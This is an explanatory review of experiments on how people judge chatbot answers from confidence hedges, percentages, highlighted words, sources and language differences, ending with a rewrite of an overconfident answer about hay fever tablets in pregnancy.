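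People's confidence fell with each step in the model's wording from "sure" to "not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra hundred words don't seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, where 0.5 is guessing. Both figures are low partly because the hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the model's real confidence.

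A language model can write a hundred fluent words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one. Length may be a better clue to understanding when a person is talking, since people who can explain something at length often understand it. Sun (2026) adds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

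The first experiment probably exaggerates how far people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who were used to asking chatbots easier questions had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

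Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently reliable.

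When the model's wording matched its confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is mainly useful to someone who can look up the correct one, ask an expert or wait.

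### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group of 114 had no AI. The others saw answers, with links, that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023. The researchers had picked the questions so that four of Copilot's eight answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

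| | Final answers that were right | Agreed with the AI's right answers | Agreed with the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 35% |
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 52% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 60% |

The group with no AI never saw the AI's answers, so their "agreement" only means that they reached the same conclusion. Among participants who did see the answers, first-person hedges cut agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points and left agreement with right answers about the same. Impersonal hedges had roughly half the effect, and their effects on agreement and accuracy could be due to chance. The researchers had not originally planned to compare right and wrong answers, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall rise in accuracy.

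This result is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google."

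Random hedges would help people less if the AI were more accurate. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge on a right answer lowered their accuracy by about 12 points, and a hedge on a wrong answer raised it by about 15. When half the answers are wrong, random hedges therefore raise accuracy slightly on average. If the AI were right 90% of the time, each hedge would lower accuracy by about nine points on average (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 15). The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about two points. Today's models make far fewer mistakes than Copilot did on these questions, so random hedging now does more harm.

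People who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), so a company might remove them. But people may respond better to hedges that are accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Radensky and others (2023) with a music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most.

### Hedging the right answers and the wrong ones

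*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. It uses recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person usually can't see which piece the AI has chosen. The AI chose the right piece only about 36% of the time in these recordings.

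The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in Britain, who took the position of the person giving instructions. After each move, they said whether they would accept it. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
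| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was least sure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Adding hedges to the wrong moves helped people about as much as showing them the board. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed the hedges accordingly, which no chatbot on the market can do.

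A real system would have to rely on its own estimate of its uncertainty, as in the fourth version. GPT-4.1's uncertainty flagged 42 moves in that version, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the flags were little better than random. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. Neither change was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the hedges helped.

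People also accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the AI failed to hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when they saw descriptions alone. The difference may be due to chance, but someone who has seen a system hedge several times could plausibly take the absence of a hedge as a good sign. Developers who add hedges to some answers should therefore check the unhedged ones too.

The precise description produced much of the effect, even without a hedge. GPT-4.1 often repeated people's own vague words, which gave them nothing to compare with what they had meant. Once the message described the piece, they could spot a mismatch. "Your hay fever tablets are safe" has the same fault, because it repeats the user's words. If the chatbot writes "loratadine is safe", the user can check the packet to see whether her tablets contain loratadine.

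These people were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. Someone playing a real game, or taking real tablets, might pay more attention.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 American graduates who didn't work in medicine. The graduates answered eight medical questions of the kind Kim and colleagues used, with help from GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone could open links and search the web.

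A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information, and the rest saw one of three displays:

- a bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer
- a diagram of the steps in the argument, with a figure for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI to 73%, from 67% among those who saw no confidence information. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading made people less cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. The shading was also based on token probabilities, which can be split between two harmless synonyms but high for a false dose.

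The diagram of steps did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no confidence information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The paper reports lower click rates in a second analysis, so the direction of the change in clicks is more certain than its size. The researchers think the diagram may have let people judge the answer without leaving the page. The diagram also made people less sure of their own answers.

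None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Every group got between 62% and 66% right, including the groups that checked less. The questions may have been so hard that checking rarely settled them. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident in the result, but got half the answers wrong.

The study can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each level also used a different kind of picture and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The study also didn't include the simplest option, a sentence such as "I'm unsure about the dose" next to the dose.

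### What "85% confident" means to readers

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues first interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They showed the users answers with labels such as "85%" and asked what the labels meant. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was true, or the share that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

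As with the 30% chance of rain, nobody had told the readers what the percentage referred to. Eight young people is too small a sample to show how common each reading is, but the differences matter. Someone who thinks that 85% of an answer is true will trust its main point and worry about the details, even if the other 15% is the chance that the main point is wrong.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, which for the drug question was a dose five times too high. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, in the form of a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. This sign was equally likely to appear with a right or a wrong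 answer.

People rated answers labeled with high confidence 3.77 on average and answers labeled with low confidence 3.62, on a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. It is small, given that a reader who believed a stated confidence of 30% should have thought the answer probably wrong. Many people may not have noticed the label, or may have judged the answer by how it read. They also had no reason to believe the label, since they had never seen this chatbot get anything right or wrong.

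The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of confidence sign no longer made any difference, but the level of confidence did, as trust fell further after an error when the chatbot had appeared confident. Confidence signs may still be useful, because their purpose is to help people before they know the truth.

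In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people gradually corrected for an AI's misleading confidence signals as they saw which answers were right. Their model of this learning separates a person's overall trust in the system from how much that trust changes with the stated confidence. Someone with too little overall trust doubts every answer, while someone insensitive to stated confidence treats an answer given with 60% confidence the same as one given with 90%.

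Few chatbot users get feedback like this. If the pregnant woman takes her tablets and has a healthy baby, she won't know whether the chatbot was right about the tablets, because most babies are healthy anyway. She can't learn from experience to correct for its "90%", so the developer has to make the figure accurate and explain it.

### The same hedge in another language

A hedge that works in English may not work in translation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Everyone played Zhou and colleagues' trivia game in both English and their other language, deciding from an AI's opening words whether to rely on it.

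Japanese speakers hedge more often than English speakers. When researchers asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty in its answers, it also hedged more in Japanese, in 59% of answers compared with only about 4% in English. The extra hedging did not necessarily make the Japanese answers safer, because the same people relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese, including the hedges, than in English. This may have been reasonable, since a phrase that speakers use routinely is weak evidence that they are unsure.

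People relied on confident phrases 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. When GPT-4o used such phrases, it was wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying these rates suggests that for every 100 confident answers, a reader would rely on about 12 wrong ones in Japanese and 7 in English. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

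Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", even more than on one that expresses certainty. A developer who leaves out all mention of confidence therefore still influences how much people rely on the system's answers.

### Links that people don't open

Many people would rather see a source than a confidence figure. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, reading the sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common.

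People check sources less often than they say. Kim and colleagues recorded participants opening at least one link for about a third of the questions, but they said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer."

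Links to sources can make an answer more convincing even when people don't open them. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw source icons trusted the answer slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, although the icons appeared under wrong answers as well as right ones. Warren and colleagues also describe a later study by Sunnie Kim and others, in which sources made people more confident. Checking those sources helped people decide when to rely on the AI, but they still accepted some wrong answers.

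The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the passage supporting each claim so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for it. Some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. A quoted passage takes seconds to read, but the system has to copy it from the real page, because a model that writes the quotation from memory may invent that too.

### Doctors and patients

The people in these experiments mostly answered set questions about things that didn't affect them. Kim and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they ask about their own symptoms.

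Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and others (2020) in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, yet made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they couldn't do better when its confidence was low. Confidence figures could be more useful to doctors who use an AI's risk predictions, because doctors have knowledge of their own. A doctor who has examined the patient might do better than the AI when its confidence is low. But if the AI also has low confidence on the scans that doctors find hardest, the figure will mostly repeat what she already knows.

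When a patient asks a chatbot about a test result, the reply can contain two kinds of probability, which makes it harder to interpret. Suppose the woman with the positive microdeletion screen reads: "There is a 9% chance that your baby has the deletion. I am 90% confident." The 90% is the chatbot's confidence in its explanation, but she could easily take it as the chance that her baby is affected.

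The reply would be safer if it gave one probability and explained plainly what could change it: "About 9 of 100 women with this result are carrying a fetus with the deletion. I have assumed that your laboratory's test has average accuracy. Your genetic counsellor can tell you the figure for your test." None of the experiments in this section tested a reply like this.

### When no answer is better

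Kim and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of when a chatbot should decline to answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, people scored 65% without AI, because nearly all of them searched the web, and only 33% with the AI's unhedged answers. On the questions the AI got right, people scored 78% without its answers and 88.5% with them.

Suppose that people would search just as carefully if the chatbot declined. If *p* is the chance that its answer is right, the chance that the user ends up with the right answer is then:

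- If the chatbot answers: 0.885 × *p* + 0.33 × (1 − *p*)
- If it declines: 0.78 × *p* + 0.65 × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 75%. Below that, these users would have done better without an answer. The threshold is based on only four questions of each kind. It would be lower for someone who has no other source, or for answers with a well-placed hedge. It also assumes that the chatbot has an accurate estimate of *p*.

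A chatbot can often ask a question instead of declining, but models don't do it much. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, though it placed the wrong piece nearly half the time. GPT-5.5 asked after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

### Rewriting an overconfident answer

The experiments support some design choices directly. Others are inferences from what went wrong.

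| Design choice | What experiments have tested | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a percentage refers to | Interviews showed that people read "85% confident" in several ways | That an explanation would correct them |
| Attach doubt to the claim it concerns | Hedges on wrong moves helped; shaded words and step diagrams didn't improve accuracy | That a sentence beside the doubtful claim would work better |
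| Keep answers short | Extra length raised confidence without improving judgement | That shorter answers lead to better decisions |
| Name specifics the reader can check | Precise descriptions helped people reject wrong moves in a puzzle | That this also works for medical answers |
| Quote the source | People often don't open links | That they would read a quotation and judge it well |
| Decline or ask when confidence is low | People without AI did better on questions that it got wrong | That they would search as carefully after a refusal |

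The pregnant woman's chatbot might have answered her like this:

"Yes, hay fever tablets are safe in pregnancy. Antihistamines work by blocking histamine, the chemical that makes you sneeze and makes your eyes itch. They have been around for decades, and doctors all over the world recommend them every day. Modern versions rarely cause drowsiness, and most people feel better within a few hours. You can carry on taking your tablets as normal. Confidence: 90%."

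A better answer would be:

"I can't tell whether your tablets are safe until I know what is in them. What active ingredients does the packet list? If loratadine is the only one, doctors often recommend it in pregnancy, and I can show you the NHS advice. If there is also a decongestant, such as pseudoephedrine, I suggest asking a pharmacist before you take any more."

In the second answer, the chatbot rightly expresses doubt about what the packet contains, which the woman can check. It leaves out the facts about histamine, which made the first answer sound knowledgeable but were irrelevant to her question. If she replies that the packet lists only loratadine, the chatbot should quote the sentence from the NHS page and link to it.

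The "90%" was removed because nothing supported it. A developer who had asked pharmacists to check a sample of answers could write: "Pharmacists checked 200 of this chatbot's answers about medicines in pregnancy, and 180 were right." The user would then know what the 90% was a percentage of, but not whether the answer she received was wrong.

Nobody has tested this rewrite. A developer could show a few hundred pregnant women either the original answer or the rewrite, along with a picture of a packet. Half the packets would list only loratadine, and half would also list a decongestant. If the rewrite works, women who see it with the first packet will keep taking their tablets, and women who see it with the second will ask a pharmacist. If both groups stop taking their tablets, the rewrite has only made them more cautious.
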